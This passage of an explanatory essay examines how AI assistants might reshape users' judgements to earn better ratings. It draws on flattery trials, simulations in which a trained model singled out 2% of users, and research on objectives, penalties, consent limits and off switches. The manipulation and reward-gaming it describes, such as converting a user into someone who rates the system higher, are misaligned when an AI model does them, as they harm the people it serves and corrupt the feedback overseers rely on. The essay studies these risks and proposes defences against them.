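The flattered group also became less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This was a planned but exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

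Nevertheless, it is the closest thing in these studies to an observed change in people's standards. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but the flattered group found it less satisfying. People in the neutral group felt more understood by others than by the chatbot, by 0.56 of a point. The gap was only 0.13 in the flattered group. This narrowing may partly explain the fall in satisfaction, as it accounted for about two fifths of it statistically. Joan could likewise start to find her card game disappointing even though the game hadn't changed.

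The researchers measured how much time people spent with others, not how those meetings went. Another possibility is that someone who had heard for weeks that she was right became worse company and her friends treated her less warmly, in which case her lower rating would be accurate.

Flattered people felt no less understood by others than the neutral group did, and they were no less open to the possibility that they were wrong. They also didn't clearly think better of themselves. About 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot didn't finish all 12 conversations, but the share was similar for each version, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

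If flattery gradually made people easier to please, their ratings of the chatbot should have risen from one session to the next. Their ratings of how understood they felt did rise, and rose faster with the flattering version. But their mood after a conversation and their certainty stayed level or fell slightly. So there is only weak evidence that the chatbot would have earned better ratings by changing its users.

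The final survey came at the end of the three weeks, so the trial can't show whether any of these changes outlasted the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

Longer records are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during the year they studied, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They couldn't tell how much of this came from users relying on Claude more, from new Claude models released shortly before the sharp rise, or from a change in who gave ratings.

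### The experiment nobody has run

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) observed that much of what scientists know about how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, and that surprisingly little research had measured how AI changes people's preferences over time. The newer studies fill part of this gap, but each lacks something that another has.

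| Study or incident | Why the AI pleased people | Whose judgements | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Training on thumbs-ups | Simulated users | One or two exchanges in most tests |
| GPT-4o update, described by OpenAI | Training that included thumbs-ups, among other changes | ChatGPT users | A few days, with no published measure of changes in users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude's ordinary training, and users who sought agreement | Claude users | One conversation at a time |
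| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions from the researchers | Volunteers | One reply or one conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructions from the researchers | Volunteers | Up to three weeks |

To demonstrate the whole process, researchers would need a system that had learned from real people's ratings for months. They would have to show that these people's judgements had changed more than those of similar people without the system, and that this change had raised the system's ratings. Williams and colleagues say they used simulated users instead because repeatedly releasing a model and retraining it on real ratings would be very expensive and, in a setting like therapy, could be unethical.

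The effects in the three-week trial were small even though the researchers had told the chatbot to flatter people, so an ordinary assistant without that instruction might affect them even less. This argument is reasonable for the chatbots that most people use now and then, but weaker for an assistant like Joan's. The trial's chatbot kept no memory of past conversations and did not learn from its users' ratings. Joan's assistant remembers her and talks to her every day, and its manufacturer keeps adjusting it towards whatever satisfies her.

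Small average effects can also hide large effects on a few people, as they did when the trained model singled out 2% of its users. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that flattery had a larger effect on people who had weaker social ties or trusted AI advice more. But their trial probably included very few people in serious trouble. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. If about one volunteer in 300 was that vulnerable, each of the trial's four groups would have contained about one such person.

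## Choosing an objective that gives less reason to change the judge

The company that makes Joan's assistant has to decide what the assistant should maximise without waiting for an experiment that nobody has run. Her judgement will probably change over the winter, so the company has to choose which version of her does the scoring. It could use Joan as she is each day, as she was when she signed up, as she will be when she looks back in spring, or as she would have been if she had never had an assistant.

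### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, using the model in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Let R(θ, t) be the points that a person in state of mind θ would give to what happens at step t. Over H steps, the total is

R(θ, 0) + R(θ, 1) + … + R(θ, H − 1)

Most of the objectives differ only in which θ the designers put into this sum. Real-time reward, the objective that converts Bob, uses the person's state of mind at each step, so θ changes over time.

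| Whose judgement counts | Rule | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Score each step by her judgement at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | The system can gain by turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final | Score the whole period by her judgement at the end | People often understand events better afterwards | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
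| Initial | Score the whole period by her judgement at the start | The system gets no direct credit for changing her later judgement | Lock-in, and perhaps misery for her later self |
| Naturally evolving | Score each step by the judgement she would have had by then without the system | She can change her mind in her own way | It gives no credit for helping her judge better than she would have alone, and can still permit unwanted influence |
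| Influence-constrained | Use her current judgement, but allow only plans that leave the development of her judgements as it would have been | It rules out influence altogether | Doing nothing is often the only plan left |
| Short-sighted | Score only the next step, by her current judgement | The system has no later gain to work towards | Clickbait still wins, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Privileged | Score everything by one state of mind that the designers consider correct | It works if they choose well | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push her away from that state of mind |
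| Every possible version | Allow only plans that every version of her rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and choose one that can't be improved for one version without being worse for another | No version would rather the system had done nothing | Doing nothing is often the only such plan |

Scoring by Bob's final judgement rewards converting him in even more cases than scoring by his current one. Under real-time reward, the system needs at least three steps to gain by converting Bob. If only his final judgement counts, one step is enough, because the converted Bob rates what has just happened at +100, while the original Bob would have rated being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since annotators judge an answer after it has affected them.

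A privileged judgement might be what the person would want if she knew more and thought faster, as AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. But nobody can put Joan in that state and ask her, so the designers would again have to guess at the hidden preferences that Sugden doubts exist.

### Lock-in and the would-be poet

Scoring everything by the initial judgement seems like a simple way to prevent influence. If we score the assistant by Joan's October opinions until spring, it gets no credit for her growing fonder of it.

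But people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his judgement. The system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his original state of mind and wanted to be left alone, it would convert him again, because only his recorded judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues note that recording his judgement again from time to time might not free him from this lock-in, since by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

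Going by a person's initial judgement can also give the system a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did live as a poet, he would turn against that life and rate every step of it −10. A system that goes by his initial judgement would get him writing and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

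Derek said from the start that happiness wasn't the point, and people do make sacrifices for art. Those would be good reasons to defend the system if he were unhappy but still glad to be a poet. In the example he doesn't want that life at all any more, so the system satisfies only his earlier self, who no longer exists.

Several of the other objectives do no better with Derek. Left alone, he would stay ambitious, so scoring by his naturally evolving judgement has the same result. If his final judgement counts, the best plan is the even odder one of keeping him writing until the last step and then stopping, so that he is an ambitious non-poet again when he judges.

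A designer could instead have the system check the person's judgement before each decision and plan as though that judgement would never change. Such a system would encourage Derek while he was ambitious and stop once he hated writing. This avoids the worst effects of lock-in, but once Bob had been converted, the system would still keep him that way.

### Requiring every version to agree

The influence-constrained objective goes to the other extreme. Carroll and colleagues list the best plan under each objective for five examples. Under this objective, the best plan is always to do nothing, if showing honest headlines counts as doing nothing in the clickbait example. An AI personal trainer with this objective could never nudge Diana to exercise.

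Requiring every version of the person to agree is slightly less strict, because it allows influence that all of them welcome. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But Diana's trainer still has to leave her alone, because the tired Diana objects.

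The unanimity rule can also allow influence that looks harmful. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant could frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie scores that outcome at 0, up from −1, while the frightened Charlie scores it at −5. Yet Carroll and colleagues list frightening him as the best plan under the unanimity rule, and mark it as hard to assess. This seems to be because each version of Charlie compares the two plans from within his own state of mind, so neither counts the harm of making a calm man anxious. The frightened Charlie would be anxious under either plan, so he too prefers drinking two units to drinking one.

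The 2024 comparison found that every objective either permits influence that the person may not want or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything useful. This result is more discouraging because the comparison assumes that designers already know all of a person's possible judgements and how each action would change them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

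### Learning that the system can't steer

So far the designers have known what each version of Joan wants. In practice, the assistant has to learn this while it serves her, and it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets only 1 for becoming one.

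If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. A process is unriggable if the learner's actions don't change, on average, what it will learn. A process meets a stricter condition, being uninfluenceable, if the right goal depends only on facts that the learner can discover but not change. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

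An unriggable process can still give a program reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin decides whether a program plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap this goal for having its opponent win. It has an even chance of ending up with the goal "White wins" whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps.

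The researchers then built the career question into a small simulated grid, where a program could walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each move subtracted 0.1 from its score. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program avoided asking, because until it asked it could count half of the banker's 10 points. It went straight to the money and calculated its score as 4.9, but its true score was −0.1. In another test, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The program asked the father because he was closer, and calculated its score as 5.2, but its true score was 2.45.

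Joan's assistant could go wrong in both ways. It might avoid asking her whether she likes the evening chats because it does better while the question is unanswered, or it might ask whichever relative is easiest to reach.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works, in theory, for any learning process. A system told to pursue whatever goal someone writes down an hour from now could write the note itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that person would have written had nobody switched it on, forging the note gains it nothing. In the grid, the researchers made the goal whatever the mother would say if the program went straight to her. That version scored 0.9 in the first test and 5.0 in the second.

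For Joan, the goal would be whatever she would have wanted this spring if the assistant had never arrived. The assistant could look for evidence about that but couldn't change it. Unfortunately, Joan couldn't change it either, even if the assistant truthfully told her that a tablet was making her dizzy. Without the assistant, she might still have wanted to take the tablet at breakfast.

The method also conflicts with letting people correct the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, the designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as "Joan". Joan would then be stuck with their mistakes, unless she could stop the assistant by some means that doesn't depend on what it learns.

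### Ignoring gains that come through the person

A related proposal leaves the person free to change but does not reward the system for changing her. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) first divides everything the system can affect into two parts. One part is safe to optimise, such as how much internet bandwidth a video service uses. The paper calls the other part delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

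The designers then draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If a chain of arrows runs from the system's action through Joan's preferences to its score, the system may have an incentive to control her preferences. A path-specific objective cuts that chain in the calculation, though not in the world. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a default, such as the assistant staying silent.
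2. Estimate how Joan's preferences would develop under the default.
3. For each action the assistant is considering, predict the effects on everything else.
4. Score those effects using the preferences from step 2, whatever the action would really do to her.

For step 2, the designers can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how preferences normally develop, or hold her preferences where they are now. Holding them fixed means planning as though her current judgement would never change. With the original Bob, every exposure to conspiracy theories would score −100, so the system would leave him alone.

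Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay put whatever it does, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, even through the agent's own random misstep, it takes the short path.

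The second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users were assumed to become more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

The proposal slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because it removes the reason to change people but not the side effects of serving them. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users somewhat, and an accurate one changed them more because it kept showing them what they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues say the proposal is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But the content that most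 interests someone now might also radicalise her, and they consider stability hard to prove.

This objective is also difficult to apply in practice. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity it needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They also have to observe states of mind, at least in part, and decide which ones are delicate. If they decide that Joan's health worries are delicate but her fondness for company isn't, the assistant can go on cultivating that fondness.

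### Charging for shifts in preferences

A penalty can also cover side effects, because it depends on how much someone has changed, whatever the reason. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating these changes before a company releases a new recommender.

The researchers train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model uses a person's history to estimate what she will prefer next, and the researchers check that estimate against her next choice. They can then simulate her future with the new recommender by repeatedly letting it suggest items, predicting her choice, and adding that choice to her history.

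The designers also need a list of "safe shifts", changes they trust to be harmless. The crudest option is to allow no change in her preferences. Another is to allow the changes that would happen if she saw random items, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

For each item she chooses, the penalty compares its value under the preferences she has developed with the recommender to its value under the safe preferences. Suppose she now values a video at 8 but would have valued it at 3 after a safe shift. The difference of 5 counts towards the penalty. If the designers subtract all of it, the recommender gets 3 points, the same as it would under her safe preferences. If they subtract less, the recommender keeps some of the points it gained from the change in her preferences, so a large enough rise in engagement could still make the change worthwhile.

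In simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The model predicted preference shifts almost as well as if it had known the rules by which the simulated users changed.

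Those users followed rules that the researchers had written, so the study can't show how well the method would work on people. The method also assumes that designers know how preferences lead to choices, and that past users saw a wide enough variety of recommendations for the model to handle a new one. Many real users have already spent years with recommenders, so nobody knows what their preferences would be otherwise. No list of safe shifts is complete, either. If Joan took up birdwatching because the assistant mentioned a heron, the penalty would apply as it does to any other shift that isn't on the list.

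Kanwal and Tran's 2026 framework, discussed earlier, caps influence instead of penalizing it, so a system can't make up for a large change by producing enough satisfaction. It is less restrictive than the influence-constrained objective, which allows no influence. The cap is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't overturn the 2024 finding, because designers still have to decide how much influence is too much.

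### Joan's winter under three objectives

Suppose each month from October to March, the assistant can either fill Joan's evenings with chats or help her see people. In October she would give a month of chats 4 points and a month with people 6. After a month of chats, she gets used to them, and from then on she gives chats 9 and people 3. In January she hurts her hip. If she hasn't got used to chats by then, she gives chats 7 and people 2 until her hip heals in March, when she goes back to her October scores.

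| Objective | October to December | January and February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current judgement, added up over the winter | Chats | Chats | Chats |
| Initial judgement, from October | People | People | People |
| Path-specific, with her preferences held where they are at the start of each month | People | Chats | Chats |

Under the first objective, chats all winter score 4 + 5 × 9 = 49. If the assistant waited until January, when she would welcome the chats, the total would be 3 × 6 + 7 + 2 × 9 = 43. The assistant therefore starts in October, against her wishes at the time, to get the higher scores sooner.

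The second objective protects her in October, but then the assistant keeps arranging lifts to the card game while her hip hurts. The objective is right again in March only because her old preferences would have come back.

Even under the third objective, which looks best until March, the assistant changes her preferences, though it has no reason to. It starts the chats in January because she prefers them then, not to make her fonder of them. But the chats do make her fonder of them, and when the assistant reads her preferences in March, they favour chats by 9 to 3. Without the January chats, she would have gone back to her card game. The assistant now acts on the preferences it changed.

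### Making consent and correction limits

Joan's consent could settle some questions that these objectives leave open. The designers can make it a limit, so that the assistant may not start nightly chats without her permission, however many points the chats would earn. They shouldn't add consent to the score, because an assistant that earned points for every "yes" would ask for more of them.

A limit doesn't remove the incentive to influence Joan's answer, though. Suppose the six-week solitude programme would add 30 points to the assistant's score. If a neutral explanation gets her agreement 40% of the time and a persuasive one gets it 80% of the time, the neutral request is worth 12 points on average and the persuasive one 24. The designers could have her doctor make the request instead. They could also use the path-specific method and score every wording as though she had heard the neutral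 one. Both requests would then be worth 12 points, so the assistant would gain nothing by being persuasive.

Permission should also expire. If Joan agrees in January to nightly chats "until my hip is better", and her hip is better by March, the assistant has to stop then and ask again. She may say yes because she now likes the chats, but asking gives her a chance to be reminded of what she wanted in January.

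To protect correction, the assistant must stop when Joan tells it to and must not interfere with her ability to do so. The 2025 proposals for ranking a working off switch above every other goal take this approach. It also offers a way to avoid the conflict that Armstrong and colleagues identify, if the designers make "stop" take effect at once without automatically changing the assistant's objective. People at the company could review the record of stops later and revise the objective themselves. The drawback is that the assistant learns more slowly. If Joan stops the breakfast news on Monday, the assistant may play it again on Tuesday unless she also sets a rule against it.

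Limits have other drawbacks. They cover only the kinds of action that somebody thought to list, and a slow change can get past them in small steps that are each agreed to. If Joan refuses something that would have done her good, she goes without it. She may also permit a dozen ways of spending an evening, so the assistant still needs an objective to choose among them.

### Having other people do the rating

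The manufacturer could also pay a panel of strangers to judge records of the assistant's work, and reward the assistant for their ratings instead of Joan's. The assistant would then gain nothing by making Joan easier to please, unless her cheerfulness in the records impressed the panel.

In 2020, David Krueger and two colleagues suggested a related method for recommender systems, which is to move each recommender to a different group of users at every step. A recommender that makes its users easier to please then leaves most of the benefit to its successor. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this in their simulation, users' preferences drifted less at first. But swapping also made the recommenders more accurate in the long run, and by the end users' preferences had drifted more than they did without swapping. Some of the incentive to change users' preferences also remained, because each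 recommender eventually returned to users it had served before.

A smaller change is to keep the same rater but ask about a different action from the one the system took. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed this method, called decoupled approval, in 2020. After an evening chat, for example, Joan might say what she would think of a lift to the card game. If the chat had put her in a generous mood, her generosity would raise the lift's score rather than the chat's. But she would be judging something she hadn't just experienced, and people often predict their own reactions badly.

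A panel brings back the problem of whose standards count, since Blair and colleagues found that people disagree even about what "respect" means. Strangers might give the assistant a low score for letting Joan sit in the rain with a grieving friend. The assistant could also learn to please the panel by producing evenings that look good in a transcript. More seriously, if the panel's verdict decides what the assistant does, Joan is no longer the final judge of her own welfare.

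The panel could judge only how the assistant treated Joan, such as whether it told her the truth, gave her both sides and accepted a refusal. She would still decide what she wants from her evenings. Strangers can check most of the assistant's conduct from a record without sharing her tastes, and they are better placed than she is to notice pressure she has got used to.

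## Testing whether people's judgements have been changed

Strangers who read a record of the assistant's conduct can check whether it told Joan the truth, but not whether she still judges her evenings as she would have without it. Suppose the manufacturer reports that 92% of users are satisfied and that complaints have halved in a year. We would expect both figures if the assistant had improved people's lives, but also if it had taught them to want less, because they would then be satisfied with less. Of the Claude users described earlier who had adopted false beliefs, most had no regrets.

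Complaints are still useful for finding faults that people notice, such as a jammed pill dispenser. But to detect whether the system has changed people's judgements, an assessor has to compare those judgements with something the system hasn't influenced. The first of the five ways to do this is possible only before people start using the assistant.

### Before the assistant, and without it

The assessor should record Joan's judgements before anyone installs the assistant. She should be asked how satisfied she is with the company she has, who she wants to spend her evenings with, and what change in herself would worry her. She should answer more than once over a few weeks, so that one bad night doesn't distort the record, and someone other than the manufacturer should keep the answers.

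If a person's judgements differ from this record, that doesn't show that the assistant changed them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, loneliness fell over the semester among people with and without the app, but it fell faster among those with it. If the researchers had followed only the app's users, they would have credited the app with the whole fall.

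The second step is to add a randomly chosen comparison group. Half of the people who want the assistant could get it now and the other half in a year, with both groups answering the same questions at the same times.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, describe a 28-day trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. In the impersonal group, neither share moved by more than two percentage points.

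This is good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how their preferences would have developed without it. The personal group also started well above the impersonal group's 20.2%, a wide gap for randomly formed groups of this size. But groups that start unusually high tend to drift back down, so the gap probably doesn't explain the rise.

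The trial doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse, either. In two related experiments, people had a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to the stranger. The people who talked to the AI had found it more supportive than they expected, so some of them may simply have learned something true about it.

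A comparison group is hard to keep free of AI. According to a figure cited by Shi and colleagues, about 25% of people use AI for emotional support, so some of those waiting for Joan's assistant will be confiding in another chatbot. People also drop out of studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about why people left. If dissatisfied users leave first, those who remain will seem to have grown fonder of the product. The assessor should therefore keep questioning people after they stop using the assistant.

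### After a period away

The third step is to ask again after a break. People in the five-minute experiments answered straight away, so their answers may reflect only what was freshest in their minds, as Shi and colleagues note.

An assessor could randomly choose some users to spend six weeks without the evening chats, while their lifts and tablets continue as usual. If Joan's taste for quiet evenings fades during the break, it depended on the assistant's continuing influence. If it lasts, it may be a habit or a settled taste, and the break can't show which. She might also miss the chats in the first week and rate them more highly than before, so asking her only once, at the end, isn't enough.

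*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with daily word games, then surveyed people again four weeks after the final interview. This design is useful, but a later survey tests the effect of time away only if people stop using the chatbot. The researchers also invited only people who had completed the study to take the later survey, which excluded anyone who quit early.

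### Other judges and other evidence

Fourth, people who have never used the assistant can judge the same records. With Joan's permission, the assessor could give them accounts of several weeks from October and several from spring, shuffled and undated. Suppose Joan rates her company 5 out of 10 in October and 8 in spring, while the outsiders rate it 6 and then 4. The outsiders don't know whether she is worse off, and they may not share her tastes. But if hundreds of users' ratings diverge from outsiders' ratings in the same way, and the comparison group's don't, the assistant has probably changed what users count as good company.

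Outside judges can change too. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* that the meaning of a rating can shift both when people rate their own lives and when they rate someone else's. A judge who has read 500 accounts of solitary evenings may start to find them normal, so the assessor should recruit new judges regularly.

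The fifth comparison is between what people report and how they behave or how their bodies respond. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes Amartya Sen's comparison of Indian states, which shows how far reports can depart from other evidence. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where people died younger and medical facilities were poor, had one of the lowest rates, so allocating doctors by reported illness alone would have wrongly favoured Kerala.

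The assessor could compare the assistant's users with the comparison group on sleep, walking and calls to relatives. If the users report being just as content but sleep worse and see fewer people, someone should find out why. These measurements can't settle the matter, because they don't show what a person values. The assistant can also influence behaviour, just as it can influence reports. If it has changed what Joan wants, she will choose the chats as well as praise them.

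Continued use is especially poor evidence of benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with people improved people's mood at first, but this effect shrank over repeated sessions, and the chatbots produced no lasting gain in wellbeing. People remained attached to them anyway, so a company that measured success by counting returning users would have missed the lack of lasting benefit.

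### A better life or a lower standard

Medical researchers face a related problem when some people with life-threatening illnesses report that their quality of life is stable or improving. These people's lives may have improved, or their ratings may have come to mean something different. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "response shift" for cases where a change in what people are rating doesn't fully explain the change in their ratings, and describes three ways this can happen.

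A person's standard can change, as when someone rates her back pain 5 out of 10, suffers the agony of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. Her priorities can change, as when a car crash leaves her disabled and friendships become more important to her quality of life than physical ability. What she includes in a concept can also change. After a period of depression, for example, she may count exhaustion as part of her mental health. Joan could likewise come to regard one telephone call a week as plenty, decide that company matters less than sleep, or start counting the assistant as company.

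The then-test is the usual way to look for a changed standard. In 1979, education researchers reported that people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to reduce dogmatism, yet said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed people's idea of what counted as dogmatic, so they used what became the then-test, in which people rate their present state and then immediately re-rate their earlier state.

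*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rates his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the earlier score should have been 6. By his present standard, his pain has fallen by 1 point. The other 2 points of the recorded 3-point drop come from the change in his standard.

Joan rated her company 5 in October and 8 in spring. If she now re-rates October as 9, her company has become slightly worse by her spring standard, even though her original ratings rose by 3. That pattern would suggest that her standard has dropped.

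The method depends on people remembering their earlier lives accurately and rating past and present by the same standard. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 24 cancer patients, who thought aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy. In 102 of 162 retrospective answers, patients referred to a different period from the original one, described their earlier condition differently, or both. One woman rated her current quality of life 3 by comparing it with life before cancer, then rated the earlier period 7 by comparing it with how she felt now. The difference between her ratings is hard to interpret because she used a different standard for each.

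Joan's memory is easier to distort than these patients' memories, because the assistant can remind her of the lonely evenings in October and leave out the card games. The October record would help her remember properly, but the then-test doesn't protect against a change in what she wants. If she has come to dislike company, she may give her sociable October a 2, and the test will show an improvement of 6. The person judging both periods is then the one the assistant has changed, as with the converted Bob.

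Anchoring vignettes, which don't rely on memory, are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use for themselves. King and colleagues used vignettes in surveys about how much say people have in government. In one, Alison's neighbours support a candidate who has promised clean water and seems likely to win. In another, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Everyone reads the same stories, so differences in how they rate them can show that they are using the scale differently.

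An assessor could show Joan a story about Maria, who speaks to her son on Sundays and sees friends twice a month. In October, Joan rates the company she has at 5 and Maria's at 4. In spring, she rates her own at 7 and Maria's at 8. Her own rating has risen by 2 points, but she now places herself below Maria instead of above her. Several stories would work better than one. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four stories with a five-point scale, written to suit older people and shown in random order.

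King and colleagues say the method requires two assumptions. Respondents must use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters, and all respondents must understand each story in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight countries. It checked the first using objective measures of mobility and cognition, and the second using a statistical model of the vignette ratings. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and the second held within some countries but not others.

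Comparing Joan with her earlier self avoids some of these difficulties, but a flattering assistant could still break the first assumption by persuading her that she is unusually well suited to solitude. Her rating of Maria would then stay at 4 while her rating of herself rose, and the vignettes would wrongly indicate that her life had improved.

If her rating of Maria does change, Joan may be using the numbers differently, or she may value company less. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everybody. These might help separate the two explanations, since they can detect a change in how Joan uses numbers without asking about company.

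To check whether Joan's priorities or concepts have changed, the assessor can ask her in October and again in spring to name the five areas of life that matter most to her and divide 100 points among them. If friends got 40 points in October but aren't on the spring list, something has changed, or she forgot to mention them. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, reviewed 11 methods, including the then-test and vignettes, and found that the results of all of them could have explanations other than response shift. Sprangers and colleagues add that no existing quantitative method can firmly attribute its results to a change in what ratings mean. Asking Joan to explain her answers in an interview may rule out more explanations than giving her another scale.

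Sprangers and colleagues also distinguish response shift from real adaptation. When a patient finds effective painkillers, her pain ratings fall, but they still mean the same thing. If the solitude programme teaches Joan to enjoy quiet evenings, her ratings may rise because she enjoys them more. A perfect test for response shift would detect no problem, even if she had never consented to the programme. These methods can detect a lowered standard, but to assess a change in what she wants, the assessor needs the comparison group and a record of what she agreed to.

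### How many people a test needs

Small trials can easily miss shaping. A common requirement is 80% power at 5% significance, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Let d be the average shift, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary). With two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

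2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving the shift, d, quadruples the required number.

| What the system does to judgements | Average shift in the people compared | Number needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts them by 0.1 on average | 0.1 | About 1,570 |
| Shifts 2% of users by 1, and nobody can tell who they are | 0.02 | About 39,200 |
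| Shifts the same 2%, and the assessor can identify them in advance | 1 | 16 vulnerable people, found among about 800 |
| Shifts the same 2%, but the assessor can only identify a 4% that includes them | 0.5 | 63 people, found among about 1,575 |

For comparison, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found a median then-test effect of 0.22. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups would take about 325 people in each. An ordinary trial could therefore detect shaping as large as a typical response shift in illness. The three-week flattery trial had about 340 people per group, enough by this formula to detect shifts of about 0.21.

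The 2% in the table matches the small group that a trained model learned to single out in the simulations described earlier. Most response-shift methods would struggle to find such a group because they assume that most people shift in the same direction. Finding it becomes feasible if vulnerable users are identified beforehand, but the assessor may not know what to look for.

Recording people's answers early lets the assessor use smaller groups. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first answer cuts the number needed per group from 1,570 to about 1,000. But if only 37% of people return, as in the Character.AI survey, the assessor has to start with about 4,240 per group to finish with 1,570, and those who return may not be typical.

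A manufacturer might also wrongly present a result of "no significant change" as proof of safety. Even if a study with 1,570 people per group found a difference of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to +0.07 standard deviations, so 7% of users could still have shifted by a whole standard deviation.

### People who grew up with the system

Suppose that Joan's great-granddaughter Ella has had an assistant since birth. If she says at eighteen that she likes spending her evenings with it, we can't compare this with her own earlier questionnaire answers or memories from a time without the assistant, because she has none.

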